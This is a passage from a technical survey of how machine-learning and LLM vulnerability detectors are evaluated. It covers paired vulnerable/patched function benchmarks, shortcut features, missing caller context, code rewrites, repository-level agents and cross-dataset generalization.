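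A tool that ignores the code and answers "vulnerable" with probability p each time gets both versions right with probability p(1 − p) and both wrong with the same probability. It calls both vulnerable with probability p² and both harmless with probability (1 − p)². When p is 0.5, each of these four outcomes has a probability of 25%. Any other p gives fewer correct pairs, and a tool that always answers "vulnerable" gets none.

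That last tool still scores respectably on the usual measures. On any balanced test set, its accuracy is 50% and its F1 is 0.67. For a tool that guesses, F1 on such a set equals 2p / (1 + 2p), where p is the share of samples it flags, so F1 rises as the tool flags more samples. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) found the same pattern in real models in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, which tested seven models on six sets of pairs. F1 correlated strongly (0.86) with how often a model called both versions vulnerable, and hardly at all (0.16) with how often it got both right.

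The share of right pairs can mislead too, because flipping a coin scores higher on it than many real systems do. But coin flipping also reverses a quarter of the pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore use a net score, the share of right pairs minus the share of reversed ones, which averages zero for any tool that guesses, however often it guesses "vulnerable". The score in *CLEAR* (2026) also discounts reversed answers. The net score equals the OWASP Benchmark's score, which is recall minus the false positive rate. Recall is the share of pairs with both right plus the share with both called vulnerable, and the false positive rate is the share with both called vulnerable plus the share reversed, so subtracting one from the other leaves right minus reversed.

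### The results from 2024

Ding and colleagues tested models on PrimeVul's 564 pairs. The first two rows of the table give the guessing baselines.

| | Both right | Both called vulnerable | Both called harmless | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Always "vulnerable" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| StarCoder2, fine-tuned | 2.30% | 8.16% | 88.30% | 1.24% |
| GPT-4, shown two examples | 5.14% | 71.63% | 21.45% | 1.77% |
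| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 12.94% | 54.26% | 24.47% | 8.33% |

StarCoder2, trained on PrimeVul's full training set, where only 3% of functions are vulnerable, classified nearly every function as harmless. GPT-4 tended to classify functions as vulnerable. Ding and colleagues concluded that even GPT-4 did no better than random guessing, which got 22.7% of pairs right in their run.

That judgment was slightly too harsh. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got about 73 pairs right and reversed 47. Random guessing would split those 120 pairs about evenly, and would produce a split this lopsided only about one time in 50. GPT-4 could tell a few flaws from their fixes, but far too few to be useful.

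### What newer models can tell from the function alone

The raw share of pairs that models get right has changed little since. On 200 of PrimeVul's pairs, Cichoń and Dmitruk measured 9% for Claude Opus 4.8, 8% for GPT-5.2, 17% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 18% for Grok 4.3, each with an uncertainty of about five points. On 90 pairs, giving GPT-5.2 more room to reason by raising its output limit from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens (fragments of words) increased its share only from 6.7% to 8.9%, which could be chance.

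The kind of error has changed, however. On a larger set of 1,000 pairs, drawn partly from PrimeVul, Opus 4.8 labeled both versions correctly in 17.7% of pairs and got both wrong in only 1.9%. When it gave the two versions different answers, it was right nine times out of ten, compared with about six in ten for GPT-4 on the older test. Grok 4.3 got both right in 25.4% of pairs and both wrong in 3.7%. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different pairs, but the best models can now distinguish a flaw from its fix in a minority of cases, which earlier results suggested they couldn't do. For most pairs they still give both versions the same answer, as Opus did 80% of the time and GPT-5.2 did 87% of the time.

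Smaller models have improved less. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested 68 models or configurations, most of them open models that anyone can download, and 37 had net scores indistinguishable from zero. Seven models tuned specifically for security scored between −3 and +4 points. The test used a single prompt that asked for the verdict before the justification, which may have lowered the scores of models that don't reason before they answer.

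The models' internal activity holds more information than their answers do. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the numbers that a model computes while reading a function. On pairs of nearly equal length, it typically ranked the vulnerable version as more suspicious 78% of the time. They scored the written answers of six models in the same way, and those answers were right 50% to 57% of the time. Ranking two versions is easier than judging one, and the classifier mostly detected code that a fix had added. Where the fix removed code, its accuracy dropped to 55%, close to chance.

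### Trained detectors and teams of models

Several systems add training, extra material or more than one model. *Security Is Relative* (Wang and Huang, 2026) collects earlier results on PrimeVul's pairs and adds its own system, Phoenix. *VulTriage* (2026) describes a detector that gives the model three kinds of extra context.

| System | PrimeVul pairs right |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 15.4% |
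| VulTrial: four GPT-4o agents argue as in a courtroom | 18.6% |
| RASM-Vul: DeepSeek-V3 with a library of past flaws | 21.4% |
| VulTrial with fine-tuning | 22.1% |
| VulTriage | 33.8% |
| Phoenix without its specification | 19.9% |
| Phoenix with its specification | 64.4% |

Phoenix's 64.4% is by far the highest figure, but its task is easier. One model first reads both versions of the function, the CVE description and the developers' commit message. A second model uses what the first produces to write a short specification of secure behaviour. For Larkspur, it might be "given a row wider than the block, the function rejects the image". A third model then checks each version separately against the specification.

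Wang and Huang argue that this isn't leakage, because the third model never sees the other version and a project could take such specifications from its own tests or security policies. Some projects could do that, but in this experiment the specification describes what the fix added, and nobody has that description before the flaw is found. The 64.4% therefore measures how well a model checks a known rule, and 19.9% is the figure to compare with the other systems.

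VulTriage's own figure of 33.8% is therefore the best result in the table without such help. VulTriage flagged 81% of the vulnerable functions, but also 54% of the patched ones.

Reva, which also trains a classifier on a model's internal activity, reports accuracy per function instead. It reached about 66% on held-out parts of PrimeVul's training pairs, where guessing gives 50%. That corresponds to a net score of about 32 points, but it doesn't determine how many pairs had both functions classified correctly.

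### Agents that can read the whole project

For some pairs, it's impossible to tell which version is vulnerable from the function alone because the answer depends on code elsewhere. Two benchmarks therefore let an agent read the rest of the project.

*Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (Yildiz, Teo and colleagues, 2025) introduces JitVul, a benchmark of 879 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions based on PrimeVul, with at most ten pairs per kind of weakness. Each function comes with a snapshot of its project, which averages nearly 3,000 code files. An agent can look up which functions call the one under test, which functions it calls, and the code of any of them.

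| System on JitVul | F1 | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, function alone | 66.0 | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o, function alone, step by step | 62.2 | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o agent, step by step | 58.1 | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini agent with worked examples | 56.8 | 20.2% |

Ranking these four systems by F1 gives the exact reverse of their ranking on the pairs. Plain GPT-4o labelled nearly everything vulnerable, and its F1 was just below that of a program that labels everything vulnerable. Yildiz and colleagues also noticed that models tend to overanalyse the patched version, speculating about problems with the newly added check.

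The agents did better on RepoPairBench, which Sun and Meng built from 100 Python flaws disclosed between 2021 and 2025 (*DREA*, 2026). One of them, CVE-2021-43781, is in software for managing draft records. The function that publishes a draft checks whether the user may publish, so it looks safe. But it doesn't pass the draft to that check, and the project's default rule lets anyone publish. The fix passes the draft. To see the flaw, a model has to find the default rule in another file or notice that the neighbouring functions all pass the draft.

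Sun and Meng's agent, DREA, uses a strong model to identify suspected vulnerabilities and request evidence, and a small, cheap model to search the project and return what it finds. The table gives the number of pairs out of 100.

| Model | Function alone: right / reversed | DREA: right / reversed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19 / 12 | 42 / 7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 26 / 15 | 34 / 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 / 4 | 30 / 5 |

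DeepSeek's gain is too large to be luck. The other two models' gains of eight or nine pairs out of 100 could partly be chance, although all three models improved. DeepSeek got only 24 pairs right when it searched the files itself with the same tools, so access to the files wasn't enough. It may have had too much raw code to read, or the small model may have been better at searching.

DREA's results also varied by type of flaw. With DeepSeek, it got 69% of the cross-site scripting pairs right, but on one category of access-control flaws no model got more than 20%. Each category has only a handful of pairs, but access-control flaws are the most common problem in web applications, according to OWASP's figures.

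### Checking the stated reason

A model can correctly call a function vulnerable but be wrong about why. To check for this, Sun and Meng had GPT-4.1 compare each correct detection with the CVE description, commit message and code change. Two security researchers checked 50 of GPT-4.1's verdicts and agreed with 96% and 94% of them.

With DREA, DeepSeek flagged 80 of the 100 vulnerable functions and GPT-5.2 flagged 53, but each gave the right reason for only 36. DeepSeek's lead in recall therefore came from detections with wrong reasons, which would have sent a developer looking for the wrong problem. At least six of its 42 right pairs must also rest on a wrong reason, since it gave the right reason only 36 times. The most common mistake was to blame "insufficient input validation" regardless of the actual flaw. The check was strict, though, because it counted a reason as wrong even if the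 model described a different flaw that really existed.

*ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes the model's reason for reporting a flaw in the pair score. Each of its 1,000 C and C++ pairs has a list of the statements essential to the flaw and the conditions that trigger it, and a report counts as a hit only if it matches both. Researchers checked 400 reports by hand. When every report of a flaw counted as a hit, the grades agreed with the researchers' judgement in 35% to 58% of cases, depending on the model that wrote the reports. When reports were graded against the list, agreement rose to 66% to 78%. Automatically grading the reasons was clearly better than ignoring them, but it was still wrong about a quarter of the time.

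On ChainVul, whether working as an agent helped depended on the model. Sun and colleagues tested models as agents and in a single pass, with the same relevant code in both setups. Working as an agent raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's share of pairs judged correctly by 15 points, but the stronger GPT-5.5 did slightly worse as an agent.

### When the patched version is still flawed

"Patched" means only that developers fixed one documented flaw. Wang and Huang read the 97 patched functions that Phoenix had flagged and judged that 17 still had a real security problem. In one, from the emulator QEMU, the developers had left themselves a note to detect a buffer that's too short, which was the gap Phoenix had reported.

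A patched function may also need another patch later. PrimeVul's test pairs include two identical copies of a function from the programming language mruby. One is labelled harmless because it fixes CVE-2022-0717, and the other is labelled vulnerable because it still contains CVE-2022-1276. A detector that always gives the same answer for the same code will get one of them wrong.

RepoPairBench counts any report of a flaw in a patched function as a false positive, even if the flaw is real. ChainVul does so only if the report describes the flaw that the developers fixed, which seems fairer.

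Remaining flaws explain only a small part of the low scores. Phoenix's 17 cases are about 4% of the patched functions it examined. In VulSpot's C and C++ data, roughly one in 11 patched functions later needed another security fix. Models often flag around half of the patched functions, so most of those alarms must be false.

### Do pairs need to resemble practice?

In a paired dataset, half the functions are vulnerable. DREA with DeepSeek had a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 45%, so 64% of its alarms were correct. If only one function in 100 were vulnerable and both rates stayed the same, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. That estimate is probably too low, because newly patched functions, like the OWASP Benchmark's decoys, are unusually hard to recognize as safe.

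Paired benchmarks also show the model which function to examine. Even the agents on JitVul and RepoPairBench start from the function that developers later repaired, whereas a team scanning a 3,000-file project doesn't know where to start. The selection rules also favour small, tidy fixes. RepoPairBench excludes every commit that adds a function or a file, so it can't include a flaw that developers repaired by writing a new validation function.

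Supporters of pairs can reply that this criticism misunderstands what the pairs are for. Ding and colleagues introduced their pairs to test whether a model relies on superficial patterns in the text. For practical usefulness they proposed a separate measure, the share of flaws missed at a capped false positive rate. This is a good answer to the complaint about base rates, because a test for reliance on superficial patterns doesn't need to contain the same share of vulnerable code as real software.

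Scores on pairs of vulnerable and patched code are an imperfect measure of understanding. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's set, the patched version is longer in 87.5% of pairs, so a rule that labels the shorter version vulnerable would be right that often without reading any code. A model that sees one version at a time can't apply this rule directly, but a detector trained on pairs can learn that an extra check usually means a fix. Right answers given for the wrong reasons also inflate the score. The score can understate understanding too, because a model may fail a pair when the function alone doesn't contain the answer. Nobody has measured how many of Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs a human expert would get right. Pairs test understanding much better when the scoring also checks the model's reasons and the model has access to the whole project.

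Pairs do match one ordinary task, rescanning code after a repair. Suppose a scanner reports Larkspur's overflow, the volunteers add the width check, and the next scan reports the same overflow. The first report was valuable, even though the scanner would get this pair wrong. But the volunteers now have to work out whether their repair failed or the scanner can't recognise it, and they'll face the same question after every fix.

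## Missing context and shortcuts in function-level tests

Function-level tests are based on the assumption that a function's own code shows whether it is vulnerable. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) argue that it almost never does. They collected the 81 papers on machine-learning detectors that 12 leading conferences and journals published from 2020 to 2024. In 88% of those papers, and 95% of the ones from 2024, the task was to classify a single function as vulnerable or not.

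### A division that may be harmless

Their main example is CVE-2021-29599, a flaw in the machine-learning library TensorFlow Lite. In simplified form, the function looks like this:

```c
int ResizeOutputTensors(Tensor *input, int num_splits) {
    int input_size = SizeOfDimension(input, axis);
    if (input_size % num_splits != 0)      // crashes if num_splits is 0
        return error("Not an even split");
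    int slice_size = input_size / num_splits;
    /* ... */
}
```

The function splits an array into equal parts. It uses the `%` operator to compute the remainder after dividing by `num_splits`, so the program crashes if `num_splits` is zero. That number comes from whichever function calls this one. The code is harmless if every caller rejects zero, but an attacker can crash the program if any caller takes the number from a file the attacker wrote and passes it on without checking it. The function's text is the same in both cases, so a model that sees only this text can't determine which case applies.

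Static analysis researchers call a bug "latent" if it depends on assumptions about the function's callers, and "manifest" if it doesn't. In a function-level test, the model has to answer yes or no even when the bug is latent.

### Judging the functions by hand

To measure how common such cases are, Risse and colleagues randomly drew 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of Big-Vul, Devign and DiverseVul. Two of them independently read every function, its fix commit and any CVE report, which took more than 150 hours. They discarded the functions that were wrongly labelled, which left 151, and then judged whether a reader could identify the flaw from the function alone. The two agreed 98% of the time and settled the rest by discussion.

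All 151 functions needed outside information:

| What the answer depends on | Functions |
|---|---|
| What another function does or returns | 73 |
| What the caller passes in | 64 |
| Global variables and macros | 9 |
| Type declarations | 3 |
| The system that runs the program | 2 |

The researchers also took 90 functions labelled harmless and tried to invent a program in which each would cause a vulnerability, succeeding for 82. In 233 of the 241 cases across both groups (97%), the function alone wasn't enough to determine whether it was vulnerable.

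The result for the harmless functions is weaker. Many C functions crash if a caller passes them a null pointer (an address that points to nothing), so it is easy to invent a caller that makes one crash. The researchers looked for reasonable contexts, but they also decided what counted as reasonable.

The result of 151 out of 151 is more striking, but it depends on a strict standard. Larkspur's row-copying function would probably count as context-dependent too, because some other function might already reject images that are too wide. A reviewer would ask for the width check anyway. The audit also counted only the called function as vulnerable when a check in either that function or its caller would have fixed the flaw. That rule fills the sample with functions whose safety depends on their callers.

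### Scores from word counts alone

Detectors still score well on these datasets. Risse and colleagues tested whether a model could do so without information about the code's structure. They trained a gradient boosting classifier, a simple method that combines many small decision trees, using only the number of times each word appears in a function. For Larkspur, the input would include the counts of `width` and `memcpy`, but not whether a check comes before the copy. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

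The last column of the table adds a baseline, which is the score a program would get by calling every function vulnerable or every function not vulnerable, whichever scores better. It is calculated from the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset.

| Dataset and measure | Best published model | Word counts | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul, F1 | 96.5% | 86% | 9% |
| Devign, F1 | 67.9% | 62.2% | 65% |
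| Devign, accuracy | 67.6% | 63.2% | 52% |
| DiverseVul, F1 | 48.3% | 11.1% | 10% |

Big-Vul comes out worst. Word counts alone reach 86% on it, so a high score is poor evidence that a model understands code. F1 scores are less informative on Devign, because flagging every function would beat the word counts and come within three points of the best model. Accuracy is a better measure there. Word counts gain 11 points over a constant answer, and the best published model gains about 15.

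On DiverseVul, word counts are nearly useless for detecting vulnerable functions. The published model must have learned something that word counts don't capture, which could be real signs of a flaw or a subtler shortcut.

Risse and colleagues concede that they haven't proved the published models rely on the same shortcuts, since two models can reach similar scores in different ways. Some words in a function are also legitimate evidence of a vulnerability, because a function that copies memory five times has more chances to overflow than one that adds two numbers.

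### Rewriting code without changing what it does

A more direct test is to rewrite the code, as Lu and colleagues did with Juliet. A detector that has understood the code should give the same answer for both versions. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023) tried 11 such rewrites on six detectors built from small language models of the early 2020s.

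On average, accuracy fell by 2.5 points on Devign, and F1 fell by 4.3 points on a second dataset, VulDeePecker. The detectors' average accuracy on Devign was only about 66%, and always giving the same answer scores about 54%, so the rewrites removed roughly a fifth of the detectors' advantage over that baseline. Extra spaces and new names made little difference. Adding a call to a new function lowered scores by 2 to 18 points, depending on the detector.

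Risse and Böhme also tested detectors trained on rewritten code. When training and testing used the same rewrite, the detectors regained about two-thirds of the lost score. When the rewrites differed, the losses grew to 3.2 points on Devign and 5.9 on VulDeePecker. The detectors had learned to ignore one kind of edit, which didn't help them with another. Training on a random mix of rewrites helped somewhat.

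Results for a single model can also vary widely between studies. UniXcoder lost 4.3 points of accuracy on Devign, the largest drop among the six detectors. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025), which used different rewrites, found an average drop of only 0.1% for UniXcoder, while most of the models it tested lost more. Researchers who call a model "robust" need to specify which rewrites it is robust to.

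### SecLLMHolmes and the reasons behind answers

Chat models can explain their verdicts, which gives researchers another way to look for shortcuts. Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, built a benchmark called SecLLMHolmes that grades the verdict and the reason separately. It has 228 pieces of code:

- 48 short programs written by hand, half of them vulnerable and half repaired
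- 150 rewritten versions of such programs
- 30 pieces of real code, taken from before and after the fixes for 15 CVEs

Three automatic measures compared each model's reason with an expert's explanation, and at least two had to find a match.

GPT-4 did best of the eight models, with 43 correct verdicts on the 48 handwritten programs. But the models' verdicts sometimes didn't match their reasoning. One version of Google's PaLM 2 correctly identified that a filter blocked semicolons but not other dangerous characters, then classified the program as safe. On the real code, every model made several mistakes, and the models often flagged repaired code as vulnerable.

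Some of the rewrites were neutral, such as a new function name or extra spaces, while others were meant to mislead. Renaming a variable to "buffer" led models to report a buffer overflow that wasn't there, and adding an ineffective call to a function named `escape` led Code Llama to label a vulnerable web page safe. With its best prompt that included worked examples, GPT-4 went from a right verdict to a wrong one on none of the 84 neutral rewrites and ten of the 66 misleading ones. It evidently relied much more on names that suggest safety or danger than on layout.

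These results are out of date because the models are from 2023, and some could accept so little text that Ullah and colleagues had to cut the real files down to a few hundred lines.

### Newer models on similar tests

Wording still affects newer models' results. *Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases* (2025) tested such models with six misleading rewrites of the code. It found little correlation between a model's accuracy on the original code and how well it maintained that accuracy on the rewritten code, so a higher benchmark score didn't reliably indicate robustness.

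In the most recent test, agents get the whole project and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) ran seven models, including Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Sol, in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*. The average success rate was 32.8% on the original code. It fell to 26.9% after the older kind of simple rewrite, and to 19.1% after changes modelled on how developers ordinarily tidy code.

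Part of that drop may come from task selection, because Zhu and colleagues kept only tasks that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already solved on the original code. This favours versions of the code that happen to suit that model, so almost any change could lower its success. The reverse of several edits also lowered it. But the drop for the other models is hard to explain by selection alone, and these agents had all the context that a function-level test leaves out.

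### What one function can still reveal

If a label depends on code that the model never sees, the model can't always get it right by analyzing the function. A score near 100% must then come partly from something else, such as a quirk of the dataset or a memorized answer. The 96.5% score on Big-Vul is hard to explain any other way, especially since so many of Big-Vul's labels are wrong.

Risse and colleagues go further and call spurious correlations the only plausible explanation for the detectors' good performance, but more modest scores could also come from real evidence in the function. A function that divides by a number without checking that it isn't zero is more likely to be vulnerable than one that checks first, even if nobody can be certain without seeing the callers. The best models can also tell some flaws from their fixes, which would be very unlikely if the function alone held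 no information.

Models can also describe a possible flaw from one function. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) gave four models known vulnerable functions and checked a sample of their explanations by hand. With no surrounding code, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly identified and explained the flaw in 93.6% of the cases. The flaws were already public, so the model may have memorized some of them. But describing a possible flaw is easier than deciding whether an attacker can reach it, and the experiment didn't test the latter because it included no harmless functions.

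The missing context may also be something a model has already learned in training. *VULPO* (2025) describes CVE-2025-21982, in which a Linux driver uses the result of a standard kernel function, `devm_kasprintf()`, without checking for the null pointer it can return when memory runs out. The small model Qwen3-4B classified the driver as safe until the researchers provided the relevant kernel code. A person who knows the kernel wouldn't need to see that code, and a larger model might not either. Nearly half of the 151 functions in the audit depended on other functions, but the audit doesn't report how many of those other functions were as well known as `devm_kasprintf()`.

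Adding context doesn't always help. When Lira and colleagues added the functions that each target calls, GPT-4.1 Mini's recall fell from 74% to 54%, while Haiku's stayed at about 98%. Every example was vulnerable, so a program that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100%. The fall could therefore mean that the added code confused the model or that it made the model appropriately cautious about calling code vulnerable. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) also found that adding surrounding code doesn't solve the problem by itself, and *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports that the effect of such context depends on the model's ability.

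Well-chosen context works better. On the ChainVul examples that need code from elsewhere, Sun and colleagues raised F1 by 7.5% to 13.0% by supplying the code along the chain from the flaw's cause to its effect. They could pick that code because they already knew the flaw, which a scanner would have to find.

A yes-or-no test on isolated functions is still not a good measure of vulnerability detection. A model that fails such a test might still succeed with access to the whole repository, where it could check whether any caller passes zero. Risse and colleagues suggest giving detectors that access, but warn that this alone won't fix a benchmark, because a model could ignore the extra code and still score well through shortcuts.

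### Counting the findings someone has to read

They also suggest having the detector state the condition under which a function becomes dangerous. For the TensorFlow Lite function, a good answer would be "this crashes if a caller passes zero for `num_splits`". The statement is true whatever the callers do, and a developer can check whether the condition ever occurs.

Liu and Böhme (2026) turned this idea into a way of scoring in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*. (Böhme is an author of both papers.) Their tool, Creed, prompts a model to identify what the developer assumed, whether the assumption is reasonable, and when it would fail. One test function, which signs users in, gives the same error for an unknown user and a wrong password, apparently on the assumption that attackers then can't tell the two apart. But it does extra work when the user exists,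 so the response time can reveal who has an account.

A finding counts as a match if its explanation fits the CVE description, the commit message and the fix. A language model made the first judgement, and the researchers rechecked every match that it accepted. Two measures replace the usual ones:

- **Recall** is the share of known flaws with at least one matching finding.
- **Overhead** is the total number of findings divided by the number of known flaws matched.

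Creed was tested on 50 vulnerable functions with CVEs disclosed between September 2025 and March 2026, after the training cutoff of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model all the tools used.

| Tool | Known flaws matched | Findings | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepoAudit | 1 of 50 | 8 | 8.0 |
| VulTrial | 21 of 50 | 69 | 3.3 |
| Step-by-step prompt from PrimeVul | 27 of 50 | 141 | 5.2 |
| Security-expert prompt with extended reasoning | 34 of 50 | 384 | 11.3 |
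| Creed | 39 of 50 | 310 | 7.9 |

RepoAudit covers only a few kinds of memory error, and only two of the 50 flaws were within its scope. Among the other methods, the best choice depends on how many findings someone reads for each function. The security-expert prompt is better for someone who reads only the first, matching 54% of the flaws compared with Creed's 46%. With two findings per function, Creed matches 68% and the prompt 58%.

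Overhead counts every unmatched finding as wasted time, which is too harsh. Liu and Böhme checked Creed's first finding for each function by hand, and 37 of the 50 were real. Of those, 23 matched the known flaw and 14 described a different one. Of the 13 false findings, ten described a condition that a caller or another function already prevented. Scoring explanations therefore doesn't supply the missing context, and whoever reads the report still has to check the callers.

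The measure also understates the work a security team would face, because all 50 functions had a known flaw. Creed made about six findings per function. If it made as many on harmless code, and one function in 100 were vulnerable, a team would read roughly 800 findings for each known flaw it confirmed. Creed might well report fewer findings on harmless functions, and some of the extra findings would be real, but the overhead of 7.9 applies only to a team that already knows which functions have flaws.

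## Training on one dataset and testing on another

If a detector has learned the quirks of its training data rather than how to recognise flaws, it should do worse on a dataset that other people built. Most studies can't reveal this problem because they train the detector on one part of a dataset and test it on another part with the same quirks.

Lu and Lagaisse (2025), in *From Lab to Reality*, trained four detectors separately on Juliet, Devign, Big-Vul and ICVul, then tested every version on all four datasets. ICVul is a smaller collection of CVE fixes whose builders filtered out suspicious commits. LineVul and VulBERTa use a small language model to process each function as text. ReVeal and Devign (a detector with the same name as the dataset) turn each function into a graph of how its parts depend on each other.

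The table gives LineVul's F1 in percent. The numbers in brackets, calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall, use the OWASP Benchmark's scoring formula: recall minus the false positive rate, which is about zero for guessing.

| LineVul trained on | Tested on Juliet (37% vulnerable) | Devign (46%) | Big-Vul (6%) | ICVul (41%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet | 94.52 (+91) | 53.95 (+1) | 10.73 (+2) | 51.22 (0) |
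| Devign | 53.13 (0) | 60.12 (+31) | 9.34 (−11) | 55.91 (0) |
| Big-Vul | 0 (0) | 1.90 (0) | 91 (+86) | 13.05 (−3) |
| ICVul | 31.30 (+11) | 58.31 (0) | 11.79 (+10) | 51.66 (0) |
| Flagging every function | 54 (0) | 63 (0) | 11 (0) | 56 (0) |

LineVul did very well on Juliet and Big-Vul when it was trained on the same dataset, but this performance did not carry over to other datasets. The version trained on Juliet flagged 75% of the vulnerable functions in ICVul and 76% of the harmless ones. The version trained on ICVul did about as well as chance even on ICVul.

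A model can have a higher F1 score and still be worse at telling vulnerable functions from harmless ones. On Juliet, the version trained on Devign scored 53 by flagging about 95% of all functions, vulnerable or not. The version trained on ICVul scored only 31 but was better at telling them apart, flagging 22% of the vulnerable functions and 12% of the harmless ones.

LineVul also failed in opposite ways depending on its training data. After training on Big-Vul, where few functions are vulnerable, it flagged almost nothing in Juliet or Devign. After training on Devign, it flagged nearly everything in ICVul. A security team would get almost no warnings from the first version and learn little from the second's warnings.

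The other detectors had similar problems. VulBERTa had an F1 of 94% on Juliet when trained on Juliet. When trained and tested on Big-Vul, it had an accuracy of 94% but an F1 of only 0.19%, because it labeled nearly every function harmless. ReVeal, when trained on Big-Vul, scored below 1% on each of the other three datasets.

### How much of the fall is arithmetic

Part of the fall comes from differences in the base rate alone. With recall r, false positive rate f and base rate b:

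F1 = 2rb / (rb + f(1 − b) + b)

A detector with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate has an F1 of 0.87 when 37% of functions are vulnerable, as in Juliet, but 0.52 when 6% are vulnerable, as in Big-Vul.

The same formula can estimate how much of LineVul's fall from 94.52 on Juliet to 10.73 on Big-Vul comes from Big-Vul's lower base rate. On Juliet, LineVul caught 93.9% of the vulnerable functions and flagged 2.8% of the harmless ones. At those rates, it would have scored about 78 on Big-Vul, so the lower base rate explains roughly 17 of the 84 points lost. The other 67 come from worse performance, mainly because LineVul flagged 75% of Big-Vul's harmless functions.

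After training on Juliet, LineVul scored an F1 of 53.95 on Devign and 10.73 on Big-Vul. It was close to guessing on both, and almost all of the gap arises because guessing earns a much higher F1 on Devign, where nearly half the functions are vulnerable. Someone who looked only at F1 might wrongly conclude that training on Juliet prepares a detector fairly well for Devign's code.

### What else changes between datasets

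Even with the effect of the base rate removed, Lu and Lagaisse's experiment can't isolate why LineVul got worse. They acknowledge that labelling, class balance, size, projects and the origin of the code all change at once between the datasets.

Several of these differences could greatly affect a detector's score. Big-Vul's many wrong labels would lower even a perfect detector's score. The five most common weakness types in ICVul don't appear in Juliet, so training on Juliet gives a detector no examples of them. ICVul is also about one-sixteenth the size of Juliet. Some detectors discard functions that their preprocessing can't handle, so two detectors trained on Big-Vul may have learned from different examples.

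Lu and Lagaisse also looked at the datasets before training any detector on them. They used CodeBERT, the language model inside LineVul, to turn each function into a list of numbers, then plotted the functions on a two-dimensional map with sides of length 1. The centres of the vulnerable and harmless functions were 0.166 apart in Big-Vul, but only 0.007 apart in Devign. Big-Vul's two groups may therefore differ in ways that are easy to spot and have little to do with security. However, such maps distort distances, and Big-Vul's two groups still overlapped.

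An experiment cited in *Data and Context Matter* (2025) examines one possible cause, unfamiliar projects. Detectors reached an F1 of 49% on projects represented in their training data and 9.4% on other projects. The code of a company that buys a trained detector usually falls into the second group, because it wasn't in the training data.

### Earlier falls, from 2020 to 2024

Researchers have reported large falls of this kind for years. In *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection*, Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2020) introduced the ReVeal detector and a dataset of the same name. They built the dataset from the code of Chromium and the Linux distribution Debian, and tested existing detectors on real code. VulDeePecker, whose developers had reported an F1 of 85.4%, scored 12.2% on the ReVeal dataset. The F1 of a detector trained on Juliet fell from 84.0% to 11.2%. Across all the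 tests, F1 fell by an average of 73% of its original value.

Retraining the detectors on real code reduced the average fall only to 54%, so unfamiliar training data explained only part of it. The original scores had also been too high because the detectors first simplified the code, for example by replacing variable names with generic ones, which made many examples identical. After this step, about 69% of the Juliet examples and 67% of VulDeePecker's were duplicates.

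*Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on whole codebases. Its dataset, Real-Vul, contains vulnerable functions from the ten projects with the most entries in Big-Vul, plus all the remaining functions in those projects. The test set has 1,110 vulnerable functions and 913,249 others, so about one function in 800 is vulnerable.

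LineVul's F1 fell from 90% on Big-Vul to 2% on Real-Vul, although its recall rose from 84% to 90%. It produced 114,629 false positives on Real-Vul, which reduced its precision to 1%. If its recall and false positive rate had stayed as they were on Big-Vul, the rarity of flaws alone would have reduced its F1 to roughly 46%. The rest of the drop came from its false positive rate, which rose from about 0.2% to more than 10%.

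Even the 90% recall is probably too high. LineVul was trained on a random part of Big-Vul, which is also the source of Real-Vul's vulnerable functions, so its training data probably included many of them. Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. It reports an area under the curve of 58% for LineVul, where guessing would score 50%, but the reported recall and accuracy imply an area of at least 80%.

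Training on Real-Vul itself didn't solve the problem. LineVul labeled every function as not vulnerable when it was trained on the natural mix, which gave it 99% accuracy but an F1 of zero. With equal numbers of vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions in training, it reached 99% recall, but only 11% of the functions it flagged were vulnerable.

Ding and colleagues trained StarCoder2 on Big-Vul, and its F1 fell from 68.26% on Big-Vul's test set to 3.09% on PrimeVul's. PrimeVul's test set has 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 harmless ones, so some drop in F1 was inevitable. But a low base rate doesn't reduce recall, and StarCoder2 caught only about 2% of the vulnerable functions in PrimeVul's pairs. Like LineVul in the later study, it had been trained on Big-Vul and flagged almost nothing in other code. Its accuracy still rose, from 96.2% on Big-Vul to 97.1% on PrimeVul. Retraining it on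 PrimeVul raised its F1 to 18.05%.

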